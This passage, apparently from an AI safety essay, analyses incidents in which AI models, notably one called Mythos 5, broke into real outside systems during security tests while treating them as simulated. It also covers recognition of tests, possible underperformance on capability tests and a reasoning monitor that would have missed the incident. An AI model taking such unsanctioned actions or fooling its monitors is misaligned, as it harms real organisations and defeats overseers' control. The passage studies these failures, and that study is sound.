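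An unnamed research model broke into outside systems during another test, then recognised a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so one good outcome is weak evidence of a reliable disposition. If successive stretches of ten actions were independent, it would take about 13 of them for an even chance of stopping, and if they were not, the model might never stop. The same model abandoned its task in every rerun when the instructions allowed it to quit and its original target had just gone offline, which supports Plaut's case for offering that option.

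These incidents fit the view that skills carry over more easily than restraint, because the models worked competently on the real internet for hours. They fit the idea of a hidden alternative goal less well, because Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued anything except its assigned task or tried to conceal its actions. A possible explanation is that realistic-looking targets in training are nearly always simulated, so a model learns to treat all such targets as simulated. That would be reliance on a spurious feature. However, Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. Adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning, so training can evidently improve this kind of behaviour.

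Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. None had included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The weight ratio for that kind of task was zero, so clean results on other tasks could not put an upper bound on the failure rate on this one.

Two sets of figures show how much the rate depends on the situation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs, roughly 0.004 per cent, that produced the first three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The models and criteria differed, so one cannot treat the ratio of about 5,000 as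 a measurement, but a developer who had extrapolated from the lower rate would have greatly underestimated the higher one.

New tests are also limited because a model may recognise that they are simulated. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate does not establish what they would do on a real network.

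### Low risk because of limited capabilities

The second case is the argument that a whole family of models is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and alignment tests. Each kind of evidence supports the claim only if it carries over, from earlier models to new ones, from deliberately harmful training to ordinary training, or from tests to use. The limitations the report lists include the possibility that models change suddenly with scale or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

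METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

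A developer can also trust a model because its capabilities are limited. If the model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, its safety does not depend on how its values generalise. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and capability tests can mislead if a model performs below its ability. A developer who relies on limited capabilities needs better evidence about generalisation before models can carry out such plans.

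### Evidence from inside the model

The 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* describes the task of interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as tracing each kind of generalisation to the structure that produces it. This would show which features a network relies on, and so help researchers apply the transfer theorem for sparse functions. In the red-pixel example, a researcher who found that the network's answer depended on the corner pixel would know to test images with a different colour there.

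The Mythos 5 incident shows how far current tools are from this. Anthropic used one tool to describe the model's internal activations in ordinary language. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19 per cent) the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool detected internal signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

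These results may indicate that the model's written confidence did not match its internal state, but Anthropic regards them as inconclusive. The first tool's descriptions can include invented details, and some may only reflect what the model was writing. Rerunning the model with changed evidence gave a clearer result, showing directly that the model's stated doubts had little influence on its actions.

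Internal evidence could still be valuable because it does not rely on the model's account. According to Anthropic, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. An internal signal that the target was real might have revealed the incident. Before relying on such a signal, developers would have to measure how often it appears when the target is simulated and test whether it works on kinds of tasks not used to develop it.
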